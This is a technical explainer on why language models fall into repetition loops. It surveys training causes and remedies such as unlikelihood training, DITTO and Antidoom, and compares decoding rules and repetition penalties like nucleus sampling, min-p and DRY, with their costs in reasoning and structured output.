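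Xu, Wu and colleagues also argue that reusing the cache stabilizes loops. But a complete cache only saves computation. A model that recomputed everything would give the same probabilities, apart from rounding differences, and enter the same loop. Their argument is more plausible for systems that save memory by deleting the tokens that receive the least attention, since the repeated tokens receive the most and would stay. One such method, H2O, produced slightly more loops than the full cache in cases where the full cache's loop rate could still rise. But so did StreamingLLM, which keeps the first and most recent tokens regardless of attention, so the loop rates alone are not enough to attribute the increase to attention-based deletion.

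LoopGuard rarely stopped the repetition with one deletion. It intervened almost five times per text on average, because the models tended to start repeating again after it deleted the earlier copies.

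## Does training cause repetition, and can training remove it?

A neural network starts with random parameters and learns to copy during training. Ordinary training uses the likelihood objective. The network predicts each next token of a human text, and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token.

Researchers disagree about which part of training causes loops. Some blame the objective, because it scores the model one token at a time and only on continuing human-written text. Others blame repetition in the training text, or argue that training ends before the network has learned that text well enough.

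### Do small errors build up into loops?

When a model generates text, it continues its own output, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. One odd token makes the context less familiar, which makes the next prediction worse, and the text may eventually start to loop.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put limits on this effect:

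$$T\varepsilon \le R \le T^2\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the model's average error per token when a person wrote the context, and *R* is its total error over *T* tokens when it continues its own text. If errors do not build up, *R* equals *T*ε. With ε = 0.01 and 100 tokens, *R* is between 1 and 100.

One experiment tested a small GPT-2 on openings from Wikipedia, using a version of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia as a stand-in for a perfect model. The total error grew faster than the length of the text. It exceeded the lower limit by 61 percent with greedy decoding, 70 percent with beam search and 39 percent with ancestral sampling. The share of repeated four-token sequences was 90, 81 and 19 percent, respectively.

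These excesses are small compared with the worst case, which is several hundred times the lower limit for a text of several hundred tokens. It is also unclear whether the extra error causes loops or loops cause the extra error, because a loop is itself an unfamiliar context. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared continuations of human-written text with continuations of the model's own text. Continuations of the model's own text were worse, but only to a limited degree, and the difference did not seem to grow as the text got longer.

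Exposure bias also cannot explain a preference for repetition after human-written text. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) reports that a language model's top prediction was a word from the preceding 128 words 62 percent of the time, while the actual next word in the human text was a repeat only 49 percent of the time. Even a perfect model would show some of this gap, since the most probable next word is often a common one such as "the", which is usually in the context already.

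### Is the training text too repetitive?

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that models learn to repeat from ordinary repetition in human writing. They measured repetition as the share of a text's two-word sequences that duplicate an earlier one. For each of five datasets, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and scientific papers, they sorted the texts by this measure and divided them into six parts of equal word count. They then trained a separate GPT-2 on each part.

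Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. The output contained more than ten times as much repetition as the training text. But sorting texts by repetition may also sort them by subject or format, so the correlation alone does not show that repetitive training text causes repetitive output.

Li and colleagues therefore trained on complete datasets with a method called repetition dropout. The method finds every two-word sequence that occurs more than once in a training text, selects 60 percent of these sequences at random, and prevents attention heads from reading any of their occurrences. The model must still predict the repeated words, but it has fewer chances to learn to copy them. The method makes a new selection for each layer and is used only during training.

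The control condition hid the same number of random words. These are the results on Wikipedia, with greedy decoding:

| Training method | Repeated word pairs in output | Perplexity on human text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repetition dropout | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | – |

The comparison with random words is good evidence that learning to use repeated words leads to loops. But repetition dropout also raised perplexity by 29 percent, because some copying is useful. An article about lobsters, for example, will probably mention lobsters again. When Li and colleagues hid earlier mentions of words tied to a text's subject, an ordinary model gave the next mention a noticeably lower probability.

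Li and colleagues go further and argue that other remedies work mainly because they penalize repeated words. They tested this on ScaleGrad, a training method that favors words not yet used in the text. The full method cut the share of repeated word pairs from 47.1 to 12.5 percent. The share was 17.5 percent when the method acted only on repeated words and 23.0 percent when it acted on an equal number of random earlier words. Targeting repeated words helped, but the random version still halved the repetition, so penalizing repeated words cannot be the whole explanation.

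Models trained on the same data can also repeat differently. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, gave models two random tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token, using only the last two tokens as context. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M were both trained on The Pile, a large public text collection, but 43 percent of 96 starts in Pythia-160M ended in one token repeating forever, compared with 5 percent in GPT-Neo-125M. The two larger GPT-Neo models reached the line-break token most often, as the Pythia models did, but almost never kept repeating it.

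Something besides the data must therefore matter, though the models also differ in their vocabularies and training schedules. The test is weak evidence about normal writing, because in four of six models such endings disappeared when the context grew to 16 tokens.

### Do models learn to copy first?

Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, attribute repetition to incomplete learning. They trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Early in training, about 90 percent of its top predictions were tokens already in the context, and it learned only later when to predict a new one.

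This model still repeated itself far too much when its loss on unseen text stopped falling, which is when developers commonly stop training. Further training brought repetition closer to the human level, but the model had memorized its small dataset and its continuations no longer fit their openings well. Pipis and colleagues also attribute some loops in reasoning models to learning errors.

In a second experiment, Guan and Huang trained models on three versions of Wikipedia and counted how many greedy continuations ended in loops:

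| Training text | Continuations with a loop |
| --- | --- |
| Original passages | 60.4% |
| Random sentences placed together | 96.0% |
| Random sentences with almost no words shared between neighbors | 1.7% |

Guan and Huang conclude that loops arise because models rarely learn to avoid repetition beyond a single sentence. But the random sentences also contained more repeated words than the original passages, and the third version had almost no words repeated between neighboring sentences, so the data explanation predicts the same order.

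These explanations are compatible. Models learn to copy early because copying is easy to learn and improves predictions on human text. But human text contains few examples of excessive copying, so the likelihood objective gives models little practice in stopping it. Several training remedies provide that practice.

### Unlikelihood training

Ordinary training raises the probability *p* of a correct token by reducing −log *p*. To lower the probability of an unwanted token, Welleck and colleagues replace *p* with 1 − *p*. The new term, −log(1 − *p*), is close to zero when the unwanted token is improbable and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Adding it to the ordinary loss gives:

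$$L = -\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1-p(c)\bigr)$$

The correct next token is *x*ₜ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The set *C* contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct one.

Training changes the raw scores *z* that the softmax turns into probabilities. With one unwanted token *c*, the loss pushes the score of token *i* by:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = (\mathbb{1}[i=x_t]-p_i) - \alpha\,\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}\,(\mathbb{1}[i=c]-p_i)$$

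The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term comes from the likelihood objective and the second from the penalty.

Suppose a training text continues "I love oranges. I love" with "apples", but the model gives "oranges" a higher probability. In this invented example, there are three possible tokens, only "oranges" is penalized, and α is 1. The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The last two columns show the probabilities after adding the pushes to the scores once.

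| Token | Probability | Push, likelihood only | Push with penalty | New probability, likelihood only | New probability with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| apples | 0.2 | +0.8 | +1.1 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| oranges | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| pears | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Likelihood training already pushes "oranges" down, and the penalty doubles that push.

This token-level version still uses only contexts written by humans. In a sequence-level version, the model continues an opening with greedy decoding, and the penalty applies to each token in any sequence it repeats. Welleck and colleagues used this version for a short final stage of 1,500 updates, about half of them on the model's own text. The table gives the share of repeated four-word sequences in continuations of Wikipedia openings.

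| Training method | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The sequence-level penalty removed far more repetition than the token-level penalty, but it hardly changed how often the model's top prediction was a repeat when the preceding text was human-written. Training a model on its own output evidently helps it avoid loops, even if exposure bias did not cause its tendency to copy.

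With beam search, crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both penalties to the ordinary model in 82 percent of comparisons. When the ordinary model used nucleus sampling, they preferred the new model in 59 percent, which was not statistically significant. But a smaller group of language researchers preferred the new model 83 percent of the time.

The loss in fluency, relative to ordinary further training, was larger for a pretrained GPT-2. The sequence-level penalty cut the share of repeated four-word sequences from 50.6 to 4.2 percent and lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 20.8 to 18.5. Ordinary further training on the same text lowered perplexity to 15.8, so training with the penalty achieved only about half of that improvement. Welleck and colleagues count the 18.5 result as maintaining quality.

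Unlikelihood training can also remove repetition that readers would want. When Xu and colleagues combined it with nucleus sampling, only 0.08 percent of four-word sequences in the generated text were repeats, compared with 1.10 percent in human text.

### Training on artificial loops

Xu and colleagues designed a more selective penalty, called DITTO. Their program picks a sentence from the training text and copies it until it fills the model's context. The model then learns to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. For a token with probability *p*ₙ in copy *n*, the loss is:

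$$L = -\log\left(1-\left|p_n-\lambda p_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

With λ = 0.5, the target is half the token's probability in the previous copy. If a token had a probability of 0.8 in one copy, the loss is zero when its probability in the next copy is 0.4. If self-reinforcement raises the probability to 0.9 instead, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Training treats the earlier probability as fixed, so it cannot reduce the loss by raising that probability.

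Half of DITTO's training updates use artificial loops and half use normal text, where copying a name or phrase is often correct. Under greedy decoding, DITTO reduced repeated four-word sequences from 44.2 to 22.0 percent and repeated sentences from 14.5 to 2.9 percent. Perplexity improved slightly, from 25.7 to 24.3. With nucleus sampling, 0.98 percent of four-word sequences were repeats, close to the human level.

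Unlikelihood training with both penalties left less repetition than DITTO under greedy decoding, at 7.6 percent, but its continuations were often barely related to their openings. Crowdworkers preferred DITTO in 65 percent of comparisons. When Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to each model, the probability of another copy still rose with each repetition in the models trained with unlikelihood, but fell rapidly after DITTO training.

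DITTO reduced repetition much less in Li and colleagues' experiments with a smaller GPT-2, where the share of repeated four-word sequences fell only from 32.6 to 28.3 percent. Its benefit may depend on the model or the training details. Penalizing whole repeated sentences could also discourage choruses and other deliberate refrains, but neither experiment tested this.

### Contrastive training

In some models, the hidden states of different tokens point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* that this similarity causes degeneration. Their training method, SimCTG, adds a penalty that pushes apart the hidden states of different tokens in a text.

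"A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation" reports much less degeneration when SimCTG training is combined with a new decoding rule, contrastive search. That rule itself penalizes tokens whose hidden states are similar to those of earlier tokens, so the combined result does not show how much the training contributes.

Anisotropy also cannot be necessary for loops. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, found that GPT-2 Large has well-spread hidden states without special training, which lets contrastive search work on it. Yet nearly three quarters of the same model's greedy continuations looped in Holtzman and colleagues' experiments.

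### Larger models and instruction tuning

Increasing model size alone did not remove plain loops. Li and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models not tuned to follow instructions. Under greedy decoding, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, then fell only slightly at larger sizes. The 66-billion-parameter model still produced heavily repetitive text.

Instruction tuning made a larger difference, though the result depended on the text. Li and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca, a collection of requests and answers, and on Wikipedia sentences rewritten as instructions. They then measured repeated word pairs under greedy decoding.

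| Tuning data | Repeated pairs in the data | Repeated pairs in the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Training on the Wikipedia text formatted as instructions made repetition worse, so the format alone was not enough to reduce it. Li and colleagues attribute Alpaca's better result to its less repetitive text. But Alpaca also differs from Wikipedia in subject and style, so the experiment cannot show that lower repetition in the training text is the reason.

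### Antidoom

Small reasoning models still often loop on hard problems. In July 2026, the model developer Liquid AI published *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, which describes a remedy called Antidoom. Like sequence-level unlikelihood training, it uses the model's own output, but it corrects only the token that starts a loop.

The model first answers prompts that tend to cause loops. A program looks for passages that repeat at least four times over at least 60 characters, and marks the first token of the first repeat. It then collects up to 20 other tokens to which the model gave a high probability at that point. Training raises the scores of these alternatives above that of the marked token, while a penalty discourages changes to the scores of the rest of the vocabulary.

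Common starting tokens include "the", "So" and "Wait". These words are often useful, so the program limits how many training examples target each one. Liquid AI found that suppressing them too strongly damages reasoning.

The loop rates below are the developer's own figures, from a varied set of reasoning prompts:

| Model | Before Antidoom | After Antidoom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of LFM2.5-2.6B | 10.2% | 1.4% |
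| Qwen3.5-4B, greedy decoding | 22.9% | 1% |

Scores on reasoning tests also rose. Liquid AI attributes the whole gain to answers that no longer loop, because the training examples contain no new mathematics or programming. That is plausible, but the changed token preferences could also have affected answers that never looped.

For the LFM model, collecting the examples took about an hour on eight processors, and training took one to two hours on one processor. Liquid AI stops the training early, when the alternatives beat the marked token in only 35 percent of examples. Longer training tended to make the model worse and often created new loops. A successful round can still leave other tokens that start loops, so Liquid AI sometimes repeats the whole process.

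## Which decoding rules stop loops, and what do they cost?

Most users of a language model cannot retrain it, but they can change its decoding rule. Some rules sample only from the more probable tokens, which makes the text random enough to avoid loops without producing nonsense. Others lower the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text.

### Cutting off the tail

Truncation rules keep some of the candidate tokens, give the others a probability of zero, and rescale the kept probabilities so that they add up to one. Four rules are in common use:

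- Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches *p*.
- Locally typical sampling, from Meister and colleagues, compares each token's −log *P* with the average of that quantity over the whole distribution (the entropy). It keeps the tokens closest to the average until their total probability reaches a threshold.
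- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction β of the top token's probability.

Two invented distributions show the difference. After "The cat's name was", the distribution is flat, with 100 names at a probability of 0.0096 each. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", it is peaked, with 0.90 for "Paris", 0.06 for "the" and 0.02 for "France". In both cases, the remaining probability is spread over tokens that make no sense, at 0.0001 each.

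| Rule | Kept after "The cat's name was" | Kept after "The Eiffel Tower is in" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 40 names | 3 sensible tokens, 37 senseless ones |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.95 | 99 names | "Paris", "the" |
| Locally typical, threshold 0.95 | 99 names | "Paris", "the" |
| Min-p, β = 0.1 | 100 names | "Paris" |

With *k* = 40, top-k sampling discards 60 good names in the flat case. In the peaked case, it picks a senseless token about once in 270 draws. No single *k* suits both cases, but the other rules adapt to the shape of the distribution.

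Locally typical sampling can drop the most probable token. If one token has a probability of 0.3 and 70 others have 0.01 each, the 70 have a surprisal (negative log probability) closer to the average. With a threshold of 0.6, the rule keeps 60 of them and excludes the 0.3 token.

Holtzman and colleagues compared top-k and nucleus sampling in the same GPT-2 experiment that exposed the loops of greedy decoding:

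| Text | Perplexity | Share ending in a loop | HUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Ancestral sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, *k* = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) measures quality and variety together. For each rule, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 texts seemed. A classifier then labelled each text as human or generated, using only these ratings and the probabilities the model gave the texts. The classifier detects bland text by its unusually high probability and incoherent text by its low ratings. A score of 1 means the classifier did no better than guessing.

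Human writing contains tokens that a truncated distribution gives zero probability, so top-k and nucleus sampling at first scored close to 0 on HUSE, although people liked their texts. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed the original distribution back in with a weight of 0.1. The HUSE scores for these two rules describe these slightly more random versions.

Nucleus sampling has the best score, but top-k with *k* = 640 is close behind and matches the human loop rate exactly. The stronger argument for nucleus sampling is that it keeps only a few candidates when the distribution is peaked, while a *k* of 640 still admits hundreds of poor ones. Nucleus sampling can still produce incoherent text; in the story about stranded whales, it confused whales with birds. Setting *k* or *p* too low brings loops back, because the rule then behaves much like greedy decoding.

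The evidence for min-p is disputed. In *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), Nguyen, Baker and colleagues claimed that it produces better and more varied text than older rules, especially at high temperatures. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch reanalyzed the human ratings and found no advantage for min-p in quality or diversity. They also found that its advantage on benchmarks disappeared when they tuned every rule equally. This dispute is about general quality and doesn't settle how min-p affects loops.

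### Why truncation cannot end a loop

GPT-2 rarely looped under nucleus sampling because random choices usually changed the course of the text before a loop became established. Once a loop is established, truncation makes it harder to escape.

Suppose self-reinforcement has raised the probability of every token in a ten-token loop to 0.96. Ancestral sampling then has a 4 percent chance of leaving the loop at each token, or about 34 percent over each full repetition. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps only the loop token at each step, because that token's probability already exceeds the threshold. It then rescales the probability from 0.96 to 1, so the text cannot leave the loop.

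Chen and Wang call a position "locked" when the loop token is the only candidate left. They derive the exact condition for each rule:

- Nucleus sampling with *p* above 0.5 locks a position when the loop token's probability is at least *p*.
- Min-p locks it when the loop token is more than 1/β times as probable as its strongest rival. For β = 0.1, that means more than ten times.
- Greedy decoding locks it whenever the loop token is the most probable one.

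Ancestral sampling never limits a position to one possible token, because every token keeps some probability. The same is true at any other temperature above zero if nothing truncates the distribution.

Chen and Wang measured how often locks occur by giving eleven instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, sentences and other short passages copied up to 200 times. Under nucleus sampling at 0.9, 71 to 100 percent of the passages, depending on the model, were locked at every position in the last ten copies. Under min-p with β = 0.1, 85 to 100 percent were locked.

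A low temperature makes locking easier if the program applies it before truncation, as Hugging Face's Transformers library does by default. At a temperature of 0.7, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 always locks a token whose original probability is only about 0.82.

Removing truncation prevents fewer loops than the theory might suggest. No position can lock without truncation, but a tiny chance of escaping a loop makes little difference within 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0.6 without truncation, 53 of 360 structured responses from Qwen3-4B looped until the length limit, compared with 59 under its recommended settings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 40 and 54.

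Also raising the temperature to 1 cut these loops to 24 and 0, but Llama then produced only 47 percent of the requested list items, down from 66 percent. In these tests, the low temperature contributed more to the loops than truncation did.

### Penalizing repeated tokens

A penalty can help the model leave a loop by lowering the raw score *z* of the token that would continue it, before the softmax. The following table gives the new score of a token that would repeat earlier text.

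| Penalty | New score | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | *z*/θ if *z* is positive, *z*θ if it is negative | The token has appeared before |
| Presence | *z* − α | The token has appeared before |
| Frequency | *z* − α*c* | The token has appeared *c* times |
| N-gram blocking | −∞ | The token would complete a sequence of *n* tokens already in the text |
| DRY | *z* − λ*b*^(*m*−*a*) | The last *m* tokens match an earlier passage that the same token followed, and *m* is at least *a* |

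Keskar and colleagues introduced the repetition penalty in 2019 with the language model CTRL. The usual settings for DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") are λ = 0.8, *b* = 1.75 and *a* = 2.

Suppose a text consists of copies of "I love oranges." and has just reached another "I love". In this invented example, the scores are 10 for "oranges", 6.5 for "apples" and 5.5 for "pears", which give probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 would keep only "oranges". The penalties subtract these amounts from its score:

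| Penalty | After 1 copy | After 2 copies | After 3 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence, α = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Repetition, θ = 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Blocking, *n* = 3 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| DRY | 0.8 | 7.5 | 70 |

The presence penalty lowers the probability of "oranges" to 0.90. Nucleus sampling then also keeps "apples," so the text has an 8 percent chance of leaving the loop. After two copies, DRY lowers "oranges" to 0.01 and raises "apples" to 0.72, so the loop almost certainly ends.

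The example holds the scores fixed, but in a real model self-reinforcement keeps raising the score of "oranges". If its probability reaches 0.999, a presence penalty of 1 lowers it only to 0.997, and nucleus sampling again excludes every other token. Chen and Wang prove that a penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the probability at which this lock sets in. They also prove that a penalty that keeps growing eventually lets the model leave the loop, provided that unused tokens retain some probability.

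In ten of the eleven models tested with nucleus sampling at 0.9, a presence penalty of 1 left 77 to 100 percent of the repeated passages locked in a loop. A frequency penalty of 0.5 over the whole text left none locked at the end. When the penalty counted only the last 64 tokens, the default in the popular program llama.cpp, 56 to 99 percent of the passages in the same ten models stayed locked.

A frequency penalty also grows for ordinary words that must recur in a long text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a penalty of only 0.1 over the last 4,096 tokens reduced the number of structured responses that looped until they hit the length limit from 54 to 7, but the share of requested items that the model produced also fell, from 66 to 43 percent.

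### The same penalty has different strengths

Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the effect of the repetition penalty, which treats positive and negative scores differently. If all three scores in the oranges example were 12 lower, they would be −2, −5.5 and −6.5, and the probabilities would be the same. A penalty of 1.3 would then lower the score of "oranges" by 0.6 instead of 2.3.

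In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) found that the share of tokens already in the text with positive scores ranged from 17 percent in GPT-2 to 95 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The same repetition penalty setting therefore works differently in different models.

Hollows also ran five models twice with greedy decoding, adding 5 to every score in one run and subtracting 5 in the other. With a repetition penalty of 1.3, 58 to 96 percent of the tokens differed between the runs. Much of that difference follows from the first changed token, because two texts rarely realign after they split, but in four of the models the typical split came within the first ten tokens. With a presence penalty, both runs produced the same tokens.

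### When a penalty damages correct text

A repetition penalty can cause errors in text that has to repeat itself. JSON, a common format for structured data, requires the same quotation marks, commas and brackets throughout. Suppose the correct next token is a quotation mark with a score of 20, and the best wrong token, which has not appeared yet, has a score of 16. Without a penalty, the model gives the quotation mark a probability of about 98 percent. A penalty of 1.3 lowers its score to 15.4, so greedy decoding picks the wrong token. A penalty of 1.1 lowers it only to 18.2, so greedy decoding still picks the quotation mark.

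Hollows tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could write JSON that matched 200 real-world specifications. Without a repetition penalty, 97 percent of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5 percent at a penalty of 1.1 and 23 percent at 1.3. Most of the outputs that were still valid at 1.3 were for specifications with no required fields, which need little punctuation.

Applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw scores removes the dependence on the zero point. This version kept 97 percent of outputs valid at a penalty of 1.3. But in four of seven models, no setting of this version that Hollows tested suppressed repetition as much as an ordinary penalty of 1.15.

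Strong penalties can also distort standard wording. Lazaridis and colleagues found that with a repetition penalty of 1.30, the refusal "I cannot help with that" could become "I cannot help with thus" or "I cannot assist with such". The penalty pushed the model toward odd substitutes because the usual words had already appeared.

They measured the same problem in computer code. They asked Gemma 4 E4B 30 times for a long Rust program. All 30 answers passed their check at penalties of 1.00 and 1.15, but only 8 passed at 1.30. In one answer, the model replaced Rust's `writeln!` command with an invented one, `writable!`. The larger 31B model passed all 30 times even at 1.30. They tested only one prompt, so a penalty of 1.15 may still be harmful elsewhere. This risk is one reason Lazaridis and colleagues tried editing neurons instead.

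Milder penalties can do more good than harm. In Chen and Wang's tests, a repetition penalty of 1.1 over 4,096 tokens cut the Qwen3-4B responses that looped until they hit the length limit from 59 to 22. The share of valid JSON rose from 27 to 51 percent, since a response stuck in a loop cannot complete its JSON.

The benefit varies between models. Lazaridis and colleagues gave the two largest Gemma 4 models three prompts that often cause loops, with room for long answers. With a penalty of 1.15, the 26B model finished 29 of 48 answers instead of 14, but the 31B model finished only 18 instead of 16. The 31B model produced fewer exact loops, but more of its answers consisted of endless self-correction.

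### Penalizing repeated passages

N-gram blocking and DRY act on repeated sequences, so a common word can appear in a new phrase without penalty. Blocking forbids the repeat, while DRY penalizes it more heavily as the match gets longer.

DRY also has "sequence breakers", which by default are tokens that contain a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Matching stops at a breaker, and DRY never penalizes the breaker itself. This protects speaker names, lists and other formats.

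Weidmann and colleagues compared these methods on the three small models whose repetition they had measured. For those models, the table shows the share of tokens that continued an earlier sequence of at least four tokens. It also shows the accuracy of the much larger Llama-3-70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Tokens continuing an earlier sequence | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
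| None | 12.4% | 92.1% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | – |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | – |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 88.4% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 92.0% |
| Blocking, *n* = 4 | 4.3% | 81.2% |

Blocking reduced repetition the most but was also the most harmful to performance in mathematics, where a solution must repeat earlier expressions. It still left a repetition share of 4.3 percent, which is puzzling because forbidding every repeated four-token sequence should reduce the share to zero.

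A control that changed the scores of as many tokens as DRY does, but chose them at random, left repetition at 12.1 percent. This supports the claim that DRY works by matching earlier passages. In a blind comparison of texts from a 7-billion-parameter model, raters judged which text better avoided loops. They preferred the DRY text in 48 percent of cases and the text generated without a penalty in 7 percent. The study's first author invented DRY, so independent tests would be especially useful.

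### DRY's blind spot

Sequence breakers protect loops as well as formats. If a model keeps writing the same line of JSON, the quotation marks and colons in each line reset the match length *m* to zero, so *m* stays small however many copies the text contains.

Chen and Wang derive the largest penalty that DRY can apply to such a loop:

$$\text{maximum penalty} = \lambda b^{\,g-1-a}$$

Here *g* is the number of tokens in the loop's longest stretch without a breaker. If *g* is no larger than *a*, the penalty is zero. With the usual settings, the maximum penalty is 1.4 for *g* = 4, 4.3 for *g* = 6 and 13.1 for *g* = 8. DRY's penalty on these loops is capped at a fixed value, as a presence penalty is.

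To test this, Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every *g* tokens of ordinary sentences and repeated the result. Among passages that nucleus sampling alone would lock, DRY left 94 percent locked at *g* = 4, 61 percent at *g* = 6 and 0.2 percent at *g* = 8. When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 passages, so the breakers must cause the difference.

The same boundary appeared when six models generated open-ended text. DRY left 199 loops across all six, and none contained more than seven consecutive tokens without a breaker.

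Removing the sequence breakers lets DRY penalize repetition that spans them, but it also penalizes tokens that structured formats need. Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY penalized a structurally necessary token at 28.4 percent of steps without the breakers, up from 1.2 percent with them. In Chen and Wang's tests, removing the breakers eliminated loops but roughly halved the share of valid JSON.

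Chen and Wang propose adding a second penalty based on a count. It looks at the last 24 tokens, ignores breakers, and counts how often the same token has followed the same 24 tokens before. From the second occurrence on, each further one triples the penalty. They tested it on 1,800 structured responses from five models:

| Added to the recommended settings | Responses with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit |
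| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY and the count penalty | 34 | 0 |
| Count penalty alone | 92 | 1 |

Many of the remaining loops ended after only a few copies. The count penalty thus does what DRY is meant to do, but its designers ran these tests themselves, on models with at most 9 billion parameters.

### What DRY costs in reasoning and copying

Chen and Wang also found that DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, a drawback Weidmann and colleagues had not seen. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, accuracy fell from 83.0 to 68.8 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 50.2 to 38.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, it fell by 2.5 and 5.1 points, respectively.

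DRY penalizes a repeated sequence from the third token on, which can interfere with mathematical derivations because they often reuse expressions. In one case, Qwen correctly derived (*a* + 5)(*b* + 2) but gave (*a* + 5)(*a* + 2) as its final answer. Other answers reached the length limit.

The two studies used different models and settings. Weidmann and colleagues let DRY look back 1,024 tokens, compared with 4,096 in the newer study. Shortening the range raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 5 points, but the score was still 9 points below normal. DRY may hurt a 70-billion-parameter model less than a small one, but neither study ran the harder problems on a model of that size. The count penalty alone kept both small models within about one point of their normal accuracy on both tests.

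The harm is greater when the repetition is deliberate. When Chen and Wang asked for exact copies, such as a sentence written five times or a chorus after every verse, the models succeeded in more than 90 percent of cases without a penalty and in 10 to 12 percent with DRY. Ten further tasks required the same long note in every record of a data file. With DRY, every answer scored zero, and the models put extra spaces into the later copies of the note, which breaks the exact match. On a stricter set of copying tasks, using the count penalty alone recovered about half of the successes lost with DRY.

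## Why do reasoning models still get stuck in loops?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Loops had become rarer in chat models, but they returned with reasoning models. A chain of thought often restates the problem, checks a result or goes back to try another approach, so repeating an earlier step can be a sensible continuation. It also runs to thousands of tokens, which gives a loop more chances to start.

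### How often do they loop?

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Each model answered each of the 60 problems 20 times at six temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. These are the rates at temperature 0:

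| Model | Responses with a loop |
| --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within each family, larger models looped less. Looping also fell in every model as the temperature rose.

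The OpenThinker3 models were made by distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on text generated by a larger "teacher", in this case QwQ-32B. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher, but the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped more than seven times as often. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

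Looping also varies with problem difficulty. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent to the easiest. The two Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence about presenting it in plain text, which happened more on problems they could solve.

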